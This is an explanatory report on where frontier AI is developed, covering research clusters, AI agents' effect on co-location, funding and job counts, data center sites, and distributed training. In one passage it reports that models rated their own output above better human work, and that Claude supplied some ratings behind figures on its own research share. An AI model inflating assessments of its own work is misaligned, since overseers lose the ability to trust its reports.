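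Being close together seems to help people combine ideas from different fields, even within a metropolitan area. *Cities beat suburbs at inspiring cutting-edge innovations* (Grabmeier, 2020) describes research, co-authored by the economist Enrico Berkes, which found that most patents in American metropolitan areas come from suburbs, often from the office parks of large technology companies. But unconventional inventions, which combine research from different fields, are more likely to come from the cities themselves. Large companies can evidently do a lot of good technical work away from the center, though a suburban office park is still within reach of the same pool of workers.

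An AI company can spread to more cities without using remote teams. It could open an office in a second city and give the people there a whole project, so that everyone who has to think together still shares a building. Lin, Frey and Wu's findings are an argument against letting each researcher live anywhere, but not against opening a second office like this. They also suggest that a company expanding elsewhere would first move work with clear instructions, such as preparing data or maintaining software. AI agents have since become good at some of that work.

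### What research agents do to the need for neighbors

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Developers now use agents heavily in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to hand over.

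The agents' abilities vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed at three-quarters of complex coding tasks for inference. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure, which is a reason for caution.

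METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has evidence from outside the companies. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular use. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covered only one task, and because it had no group without AI, it measures the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one but leaves out any gain from the older one.

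METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. The Rundown AI reports that METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

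All this could weaken the reasons for being in a city cluster. Matching would matter less if agents had the rare skills, such as keeping a training run going when chips fail, because a company far from San Francisco would have fewer rare specialists to find. OpenAI's agents already succeed at 79 percent of the training-run monitoring tasks they receive, and a developer can run the same agent for an office in any city. OpenAI's researchers seem to regard agents as a substitute for at least some colleagues. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

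Agents could also make learning from neighbors less important. An agent that repairs a failing experiment leaves a record of what it tried, and the company can use that record in every office or train the next model on it. This would let the company copy some knowledge that was previously tacit. Most of the gain would go to developers that already have the records and the best agents, so it might help them open distant offices without helping new companies in those cities catch up.

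The opposite outcome is also plausible, because researchers still have to decide what is worth trying. Suppose a project takes a team 100 hours, with 80 spent on writing code and running experiments and 20 on choosing the idea and interpreting the results. If agents reduce the first part to 8 hours of human time, the project takes 28 hours, and the share spent on judgment rises from 20 percent to 71 percent. Having the right people together to make those choices would then matter more. The work that agents do best is also much like the technical work that Lin, Frey and Wu found teams could do at a distance, so people would be left with the part that benefits most from sharing a building.

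Recent tests suggest that judgment is still a weakness of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. According to the article, judgment may improve more slowly because developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is hard to do when success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm, and both problems apply to choosing a new research direction.

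Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent under the group's grading. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but none of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task. In research work, they tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble telling which findings were important. They also rated their own output above better work by people. An office with many agents and few experienced researchers could therefore run many experiments but have trouble recognizing the good ones.

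Cost is another reason agents might not scatter researchers. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, although OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. Moving to a cheaper city saves mostly on salaries and office space. As spending on agents grows, those savings become a smaller share of the cost of each researcher, and a developer has less reason to risk losing good people by moving.

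It is hard to say how long this will last, because models are improving so quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would multiply it by ten in a year. Judgment may not improve at the same rate, but there are early signs that it is improving. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers' advantage in ideas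 would last.

Over the next few years, agents seem more likely to reduce the number of people a developer needs than to spread the remaining staff across more places. This guess assumes that agents will be good at execution but poor at choosing directions during that time. If they become good at both, a developer will need far fewer local specialists and far fewer researchers anywhere.

### What to look for by 2031

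The share of frontier developers' research jobs in the few metropolitan areas that now have most of them would test the two forecasts better than total employment at AI companies. Based on Kalyani and colleagues' results, sales offices and customer support will probably spread as the companies grow, even if research stays where it is. If those areas' share of research jobs fell by a third within five years, for example, the jobs would be dispersing far faster than the usual 50-year pace. A stable share during rapid hiring would support the forecast of continued concentration, since the new jobs could have gone anywhere.

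New companies would be a harder test of whether frontier AI will spread out than branch offices, because a branch can draw on knowledge from headquarters. It would be strong evidence of dispersal if a company reached the frontier in a city with no established frontier developer and was still there several years later. If promising companies kept starting elsewhere and then moving to San Francisco to hire, that would be evidence against it.

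Evidence of where the people behind a model's main ideas worked while developing them would help test the argument about distance. If the central ideas in a series of leading models came from teams spread over several cities, that would count heavily against Lin, Frey and Wu's pattern. The pattern would still hold at a company with offices on four continents if distant staff mostly prepared data and maintained software.

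Agents complicate all of these measures. If developers needed fewer specialists and began hiring small research teams in many cities, agents would have weakened frontier AI's tie to a few cities. Rising pay for a shrinking group of researchers in the same few places would be evidence that agents had strengthened it. A sharp fall in research staff everywhere while models kept improving would be the hardest result to interpret, because most of the research would then be taking place in data centers, and the remaining researchers' locations would no longer be a good guide to where frontier AI was being developed.

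## Where the developers and their researchers are now

Frontier developers don't publish their staff lists, but outsiders can count companies, investment and people with AI skills. These counts give different estimates of how concentrated AI is, mostly because each covers a different part of the industry.

### The developers, city by city

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the strongest public models at the end of 2026. If only those three count as frontier developers, the map is nearly empty. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is in London and also has many researchers at Google's head office in Mountain View, about an hour's drive south of San Francisco. A more generous list, with well-known developers whose models are somewhat behind, has seven metropolitan areas:

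| Metropolitan area | Developers with a head office or main research base there |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, part of Google DeepMind |
| London | Google DeepMind |
| Paris | Mistral |
| Beijing | ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Zhipu |
| Hangzhou | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Shanghai | MiniMax, StepFun |
| Shenzhen | Tencent |

Every area in the table has several million people, though Tokyo and New York are larger than most of them and are missing.

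Elon Musk's xAI is harder to assign to one region. Its main offices were in Palo Alto, in the Bay Area, when it merged in early 2026 with SpaceX, whose head office is in Texas. A merger can change a company's address without moving its researchers, so head offices are only a rough guide to where people work.

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google left it there after buying it in 2014. The three founders of Mistral, in Paris, had worked at Google DeepMind and at Meta, which opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015. This favors dispersal, because a branch office can train people who later start a rival nearby. Companies also tend to open branches where researchers already work. OpenAI opened its Zurich office in late 2024 by hiring three of Google DeepMind's staff there, and Meta hired all three away the next year.

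Mistral is still small by San Francisco standards. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese review of technology investment, puts Mistral's fundraising in the third quarter of 2026 at about $3.5 billion. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single round that spring. European startups are doing better overall, and Dina (2026), in *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years*, credits AI companies with the improvement. However, most of these companies don't train frontier models.

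### DeepSeek and the Chinese city clusters

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company little known outside China, released a model called R1 that matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Liang Wenfeng had founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou less than two years earlier with money from his hedge fund, and he hired mostly from Chinese universities. US export controls on AI chips were in force the whole time.

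DeepSeek's rise is evidence against the view that tacit knowledge ties frontier AI to the Bay Area. Its engineers could read published papers and download other companies' models, but they had to learn the unwritten part of the work for themselves, thousands of miles from the leading developers. It helped that OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile. A follower who knows that a method works can skip many failed experiments, which makes getting close to the frontier easier than advancing it.

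Hangzhou was also a fairly likely place for a major AI developer to emerge. It has more than 12 million people and a leading university, Zhejiang, where Liang studied. Alibaba has been there since 1999 and was training large models before DeepSeek existed. Shanghai is about an hour away by high-speed train. DeepSeek is therefore weaker evidence of dispersal than a new developer would be in a city that had none. It shows that a rich technology city can gain a second important developer quickly, but it provides little evidence about the prospects of a small city in Nebraska.

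The Chinese developers in the table are heavily concentrated in four cities, two of them neighbors, in a country with more than a hundred cities of over a million people. But no Chinese city dominates the others as the Bay Area dominates the rest of the United States, so a country can apparently have several competitive developers without putting them all in one place. No one knows how well these developers would do if they were all in Beijing.

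Investors seem willing to fund research in Hangzhou. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised ¥50 billion, which would be roughly $7 billion if ¥ means yuan. That figure needs a stronger source than a list of funding rounds. Even if it is right, it is about a ninth of Anthropic's spring round.

### Borders, visas and public money

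Some of the spread across countries has little to do with where researchers would be most productive. Sharing, matching and learning pull people toward a city cluster only if they can move there. An engineer in Boston who wants to work at Anthropic can move to San Francisco, but one in Hangzhou needs a visa, and either the US or the Chinese government may object. Each country determined to have its own developer therefore tends to add at least one city to the list, usually one that was already large.

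American immigration policy could push more hiring abroad. The Trump administration wanted to charge $100,000 for the H-1B visa, which lets companies in the United States hire skilled foreign workers. A J.P. Morgan note in the second-quarter *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) says that a federal court struck down the fee nationwide and that the administration planned to appeal. The average tech wage in the Bay Area is $195,142, according to the property company CBRE (*Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback*, 2026), so the fee would equal about half a year's pay. An employer might well hire the same person in Toronto instead, which has 33,419 workers with AI skills, nearly as many as Washington, D.C.

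The fee would matter much less to a frontier developer such as OpenAI, where a typical researcher's yearly AI use costs several times the fee at list prices. A visa fee would therefore push ordinary engineering jobs abroad before it moved frontier research. A strict limit on visas would be different, because a developer could not avoid it by paying more.

Public money has mostly created research centers rather than developers. *The geography of AI* (Muro and Liu, 2021), a report for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, identified 21 American metropolitan areas that owed their place in AI to federal research grants and contracts. The federal government spent about $2 billion on AI research at universities in 2018. Anthropic raised more than thirty times that in its spring funding round. A university program can still supply a city with graduates, and a later Brookings article, *New data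 shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue*, recommended that Congress expand a network of AI institutes at 19 universities and build up the National AI Research Resource for people outside the main hubs.

A government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023. It was then among the best models that anyone could download, but it soon fell behind. A government can apparently get near the frontier for a while by spending enough money, but to stay there it must also fund the next model and keep the people who can build it.

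### Where the money goes

Venture capital, the money invested in young private companies in exchange for shares, is far more concentrated than the companies are. In the second quarter of 2026, Stanford and colleagues count $98.6 billion for Bay Area companies, $11.7 billion for New York and $5.1 billion for Boston. These totals cover every industry, though AI companies received 86 percent of American venture capital in the first half of the year. The Bay Area had 69 percent of the national total by value but only 21 percent of the deals.

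A single company accounts for much of the difference. If Anthropic's $65 billion is left out of both totals, the Bay Area's share of the money falls to 43 percent:

(98.6 − 65) ÷ (143.8 − 65) ≈ 0.43

That is still a very large share for one metropolitan area. But if Anthropic raised nothing in a quarter, AI development would seem to have suddenly dispersed, even if no one had moved.

Worldwide figures for AI alone are similar. Bay Area companies received $126 billion of the $211 billion that AI companies raised in 2025, or about 60 percent, according to TechBriefly's (2026) account of a joint report by HumanX, a conference company, and Crunchbase, which tracks startups. HumanX announced the report in *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role* (2026).

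Crunchbase's totals for the first half of 2026 allow a minimum estimate for this year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that startups of all kinds raised $305 billion in the first quarter and $205 billion in the second, when AI companies took a little over 70 percent. Digital Applied (2026) gives AI's part of the first quarter as $242 billion. Over the same six months OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California’s Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). So the share of these two San Francisco companies was approximately:

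(122 + 95) ÷ (242 + 0.7 × 205) ≈ 0.56

The Bay Area's full share must be higher, because Huxiu lists deals by two other Bay Area companies, Databricks and Waymo, among the five largest American deals of the first quarter. The share was probably at least as high as in 2025.

Funding totals are recorded where a company has its head office, but the company may spend the money elsewhere. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in the *Venture Monitor*, compares the largest AI investments to "private infrastructure finance." A good part of Anthropic's $65 billion will presumably pay for machines in places such as Indiana. The totals also leave out AI research that Google and Meta fund from their own revenue, so Google DeepMind in London hardly appears in them. Gil (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, estimates that the Bay Area has 91 percent of the value of the world's generative-AI startups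 worth over $1 billion, but this figure also leaves out Google's and Meta's AI research.

Pre-seed investments, which are small and often the first outside money a company raises, are a better sign of where the next developer might start. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* reports that, among startups using Carta's software, California's share of this funding rose from 42.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 52 percent a year later. More than 80 percent of California's total went to the Bay Area, and New York's share shrank.

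MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reports a different trend for AI startups, which have begun to appear in more parts of the United States, although over 70 percent of North American venture funding for AI still goes to the Bay Area. The two trends are compatible because an AI startup no longer has to train its own model. Stanford and colleagues point out that founders can build on models that others have trained, but that the talent to work at the frontier is "scarce and clustered on the West Coast."

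Robbins (2026), in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*, reports that newer venture capital managers closed more funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years. But this finding is about investors, and an investor in Manhattan can easily fund a company in San Francisco.

### AI jobs are another matter

Brookings has studied the geography of AI several times, and each study counted something different. In 2021, Muro and Liu compared 384 metropolitan areas on seven measures, including patents, job postings and papers at two leading AI conferences. The Bay Area had about a quarter of the papers, patents and companies. Together with 13 other areas, it had about two-thirds of the country's AI activity, although the 2023 article describes the same result as "over half." Muro and Liu found no significant AI activity in 261 of the 384 areas.

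The 2023 article covered only job postings for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. More than 60 percent of postings from the year ending in July 2023 were in ten metropolitan areas, and nearly a quarter were in the Bay Area. Brookings concluded that postings were "concentrating even further," because an earlier count had found nearly half of them in six areas. But ten areas would normally have a larger share than six, so the comparison doesn't show that concentration increased.

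Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) compared 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures and added data on how many businesses were adopting AI. It put San Francisco and San Jose in a top group of their own, followed by 28 "Star Hubs." AI activity was starting to reach more places, but Brookings called this "only modest diffusion."

CBRE reported in August 2026 that the Bay Area had 98,699 workers with AI skills in June. The New York area had 67,949, and Seattle was third with 41,591. Together with Washington, D.C., these areas had 37 percent of American AI jobs.

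It is tempting to put the Bay Area's share from each report into a single series:

| Source | What it counted | Bay Area's share |
|---|---|---|
| Muro and Liu, 2021 | AI conference papers, patents and companies in the US | About 25% |
| Brookings, 2023 | US job postings for generative AI | Nearly 25% |
| Brookings, 2025 | US job postings for AI of all kinds | 13% |
| CBRE, 2026 | Workers with AI skills in the US and Canada | 13% |

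These figures measure different things, so the Bay Area's share may not have halved between 2023 and 2025 and then held steady, as they seem to suggest. Generative AI was a narrow specialty in 2023, when few employers outside the technology industry were hiring for it, while AI jobs of all kinds include data analysts at insurance companies. Shares of job postings can also differ from shares of workers, because a city where people change jobs often will have many postings for each worker. The choice of countries matters too. Leaving Canada out of CBRE's total would raise the Bay Area's share from 13 to about 15 percent.

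A trend within one source is safer, and one calculated from CBRE's figures shows AI work spreading quite fast. The Bay Area added somewhat more than 20,000 AI jobs in the year to June 2026, an increase of about a quarter. The United States and Canada together added about 233,000, an increase of 45 percent. So only around one in eleven of the new AI jobs was in the Bay Area, and its share of the two countries' total fell from about 15 percent to 13. Some of the growth probably came from programmers who learned to use AI in jobs they already had.

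AI companies' offices are more concentrated than AI workers. CBRE reports that AI companies have leased nearly 11 million square feet in San Francisco since 2019, compared with 4 million in Manhattan. Manhattan's total is little more than a third of San Francisco's, although the New York area has more than two-thirds as many AI workers as the Bay Area. This is probably because many of New York's AI workers are at banks, media companies and other businesses that use AI but don't sell it.

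Neither jobs nor venture capital alone reliably shows a city's importance in AI. Seattle ranks third for AI workers, largely because of Amazon and Microsoft, and would look like a rival to San Francisco if only jobs were counted. Its venture funding would instead suggest a minor AI city in decline. GeekWire reports that Seattle startups raised only $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about 40 percent less than a year earlier, and that the largest deal of the second quarter was for Helion, a fusion energy company.

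A change in where frontier models come from could not be seen in any of these job counts. If a developer moved all 5,000 of its researchers to Denver, they would be less than 1 percent of the 751,000 workers in CBRE's total. A large AI workforce also doesn't mean that a city develops frontier models. Dallas-Fort Worth has 29,840 AI workers, more than Boston or Los Angeles, but none of the developers in the table of cities above is headquartered there.

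## Where computing power is built, and whether training can be split between sites

Texas has more large AI data centers than any other state, though Dallas-Fort Worth may have no frontier developer. Of the 99 sites worldwide in Epoch AI's directory in late November 2026, 15 were in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Those are the top five states, so California has at most four sites, or about 4 percent of the total. Epoch AI's June 2026 table, which gives the capacity of more than 50 sites, includes none in California. By contrast, the Bay Area alone has 13 percent of the AI workers in the United States and Canada.

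Baxtel's *California Data Center Market* lists 310 data centers in the state, for every kind of computing, with a total of 1,665 megawatts, or about 5 megawatts each. Epoch AI's directory covers less than half of the world's AI compute and mostly lists big sites, so it probably misses some AI compute in California. But the state's whole data center industry is only about a third larger than the largest AI data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, which has 1,246 megawatts for its computers alone.

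The five largest AI data centers by compute are all in the South or the Midwest:

| Data center | Place | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
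| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Near Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

None of the users has its head office in the same state as the machines. The five sites have 28 percent of the power capacity of all 99 sites, so compute is also quite concentrated, but in different places from the researchers.

These rankings go out of date quickly. The largest site in August 2024 had 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 now has 18 times as much computing power. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since then, while the record for electrical power has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40 percent more computing from each watt every year, mostly because of better chips. A record-breaking site still needs more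 than twice as much electricity as the record holder a year earlier.

### Which countries and companies have the compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. The Chinese share includes domestically made chips and is uncertain because of smuggling.

AI compute is much more concentrated by company than by building. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world total of about 20 million. Even Colossus 2 at its present size would be only about 7 percent of that total, which has grown since.

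Google has the most compute but none of the five largest sites, because it spreads its chips over groups of campuses. A ranking of single sites therefore understates its size. In Epoch AI's June table, Google's four campuses in and around Omaha had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in total, and its three around Columbus, Ohio, had slightly more. Each group had as much compute as Abilene did at the time.

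OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, though Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. They rent partly because electricity companies are wary of young customers. A utility that builds power lines for a data center could lose a lot of money if its customer went bankrupt, which is less likely to happen with Amazon.

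Chinese companies owned about 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure counts compute by the owner's nationality and leaves out smuggled chips, while the 10 percent above counts it by where the chips are. Neither figure measures how much compute Chinese developers can use, since they also rent machines abroad.

China's data centers are also far from its developers. Alibaba has its head office in Hangzhou, but one of its large AI sites is more than 1,000 kilometers north, in Zhangbei county, Hebei. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* says a national program launched in 2021 favors the county for its wind and solar power. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* notes that Alibaba had opened a large facility there in 2016, before the program began. Huawei, whose head office is in Shenzhen, has a comparable site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

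Both sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than 6 percent of Colossus 2. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 32,000. The two sites have almost the same power capacity, about 170 megawatts, but they use different chips. Huawei uses its own Ascend chips, while Alibaba appears to use the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that Colossus 1, with twice the power of either site, has 276,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times Horinger's total, so a country with plenty of electricity can still fall behind because of its chips.

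Horinger is also growing more slowly than its American rivals. Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana could have 3.7 million. This comparison covers only known sites, and China may have larger ones that outsiders haven't found.

Most of the growth planned for the next year or so is in the United States, but some very large projects are elsewhere. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI. In June, Epoch AI projected 250,000 H100-equivalents there by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028, which would be more than any site has today. The directory also includes Nusajaya in Malaysia, with a projected 490,000 in October 2026, and Sines in Portugal, with 470,000 expected by late 2027. Oracle's site at Batam, Indonesia, is much smaller, at 84,000.

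The longer-term plans point to a larger change. For the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, its staff added up the AI computing capacity that companies had built or planned by July 2025. Their figures for planned capacity omit China, because too little is known about its projects. Of the capacity elsewhere, the American share was:

| Date | US share of capacity outside China |
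|---|---|
| July 2025, existing | 83% |
| End of 2027, with planned sites | 85% |
| 2030, with planned sites | 54% |

Excluding China, almost half of capacity would be outside the United States by 2030 if companies built everything on the list. It would be a mistake to rely on this figure, though.

The underlying data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's existing capacity, and plans for 2030 are much easier to abandon than half-finished buildings.

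### How companies choose a site

Electricity matters most in deciding where to build data centers. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some places could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work." Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Companies can build the largest data centers in less than two years. A company that applied for a connection when construction began could therefore wait two and a half years for grid power after finishing the building.

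Companies deal with this in two main ways. Some look for places where the grid already has spare capacity. Utilities build enough power plants for the hottest afternoons and coldest nights, so many plants are idle for most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if new data centers cut back for 22 hours a year. That is nearly four times what all 99 sites in the directory can draw, including power for cooling. Other companies generate their own power at first and rely more on the grid later, as SpaceX's AI business did in Memphis with gas turbines.

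Developers need large plots of land, preferably with room to expand. Crusoe, for example, says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. The price of land matters much less. For a hypothetical 10-gigawatt project, Epoch AI estimates $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips and the racks that hold them, so cheaper farmland would barely reduce the total. An existing building can be worth more than cheap land because it saves time. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* reports that Elon Musk's company filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days.

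Local bans can rule out a site, and permits can determine where a company builds even when the options are only a few miles apart. The turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 data center are just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have put them there to get approval faster.

Companies care about these delays because the frontier moves quickly. The largest sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). If the single-site record keeps doubling every seven months, a data center planned to match the record at opening, but finished 14 months late, will have a quarter of the largest site's capacity. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the site had about 278,000 H100-equivalents by October.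 Horinger's first building took 20 months and had 19,000 H100-equivalents.

A site also needs fast network links, which is why many new sites are near major fiber routes as well as power lines. But the links can be long without causing a delay that someone waiting for a chatbot's answer would notice. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so it could get from San Francisco to Abilene in about 11 milliseconds if the cable ran straight.

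Researchers don't need to work near the data center. An engineer in San Francisco sends it code and instructions and gets back measurements and error messages, which are tiny compared with the data the chips exchange with each other. "A company can build anywhere and access resources remotely," said Lennart Heim, who studies compute governance, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The site does need electricians and technicians, but they don't have to share an office with the people designing the model. The reasons for researchers to gather, such as finding a rare specialist or hearing what a rival has tried, don't apply to chips. A developer can therefore keep its staff in an expensive city and put its machines wherever it can get a gigawatt of power soonest. When Stargate UAE opens, OpenAI will have a great deal of compute in the Gulf, but it may not need to move any researchers there.

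### What sites must exchange to train one model

Distributed training means training one model on machines at several separate sites. Its main attraction is again easier access to electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is difficult to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states.

In the simplest method, called data parallelism, every site has a complete copy of the model. Training then proceeds in rounds:

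1. Each site takes a share of the batch, which is the set of examples for that round. Sites with more computing power take more.
2. The site runs its examples through the model and works out how to adjust each of the model's numbers. Engineers call this list of adjustments the gradient.
3. The sites send their gradients to one another and combine them.
4. Every site applies the combined gradient to its copy. The copies are now identical again, and the next round can begin.

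The third step is the expensive one, because the gradient is as long as the model. Take a model with a trillion numbers, or parameters, and suppose each adjustment takes up two bytes. A site then has to send 2 terabytes in every round. A byte is eight bits, so over a link that carries one terabit per second this takes:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ (10¹² bits per second) = 16 seconds.

Sixteen seconds is long compared with the computing time in a very large training run that Epoch AI imagined, which has 1.8 million rounds of about 5 seconds each. If sending took 16 seconds after each round, the chips would spend about 11 months waiting.

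A developer could make the rounds longer by putting more examples in each batch, so that the sites exchange gradients less often for the same amount of data. This works up to a point, known as the critical batch size. Beyond it, extra examples do little to improve the adjustment, and the developer is mostly wasting computation. The practical options are to buy a faster link, shrink the gradient or exchange it less often. For the same trillion-parameter model, with 5 seconds of computing per round and no sending while the chips compute, they compare like this:

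| Method | Time to send | Computing between exchanges | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every round, 1-terabit link | 16 seconds | 5 seconds | 320% |
| Exchange every round, 16-terabit link | 1 second | 5 seconds | 20% |
| Exchange every 100 rounds, 1-terabit link | 16 seconds | 500 seconds | 3.2% |
| The same, with gradients a quarter of the size | 4 seconds | 500 seconds | 0.8% |

In practice, a site can often send part of the gradient while it is still computing, so the added time may be lower.

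Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, limits data parallelism much more than distance does. Placing sites 1,000 kilometers apart adds only 5 milliseconds of signal travel time to the 16 seconds it takes to send the data.

Delay matters far more than in data parallelism when chips share a single calculation, as they often do inside a data center, because they have to swap partial results at each layer of the model. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs one swap per layer on the way forward and another on the way back. If the chips were 1,000 kilometers apart, each swap would require a round trip of about 10 milliseconds, adding 2 seconds of waiting per training round even over a link with unlimited bandwidth. Developers therefore keep this kind of sharing inside one building or campus and use data parallelism between distant sites.

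Epoch AI worked out a plan for training a model with 72 trillion parameters across 23 data centers with a total of 10 gigawatts of power. The data centers would be next to existing gas power plants in an area that stretches from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Each exchange of data between sites would then take about 220 milliseconds, of which only 24 come from distance. Since each round of training lasts about 5 seconds, training would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site.

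The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of constructing the data centers. Most of the money would go toward digging up 4,800 kilometers of roadside, and the fiber itself is cheap.

The plan leaves out a serious problem, the difficulty of coordinating so many chips within each site, which Epoch AI assumed engineers had already solved. Epoch AI's older *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that a three-month training run could not efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ operations with the technology of the time, because moving data between chips would take too long. The imagined run uses 5 × 10²⁸. The plan is therefore good evidence that distance need not stop a run of this size, but it doesn't establish that anyone could carry out such a run, even in one place.

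### Exchanging less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a training method that much of the later work builds on. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, so the copies gradually diverge. After perhaps 100 or 500 steps, the sites combine their changes into one model, and all continue training from it.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the method worked with up to 500 rounds between exchanges, with only a small loss in the model's performance. That reduces the average bandwidth needed by a factor of 500. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times so the chips can keep computing during the exchange.

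Splitting training this way makes it less efficient, because each site spends most of its time improving a slightly outdated model. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the same trend continued to 10,000 sites, the developer would need about six times as much computation as at a single site to get an equally good model. This may be acceptable for a company with a few big campuses, but it is a serious problem for a project that hopes to combine thousands of small contributors.

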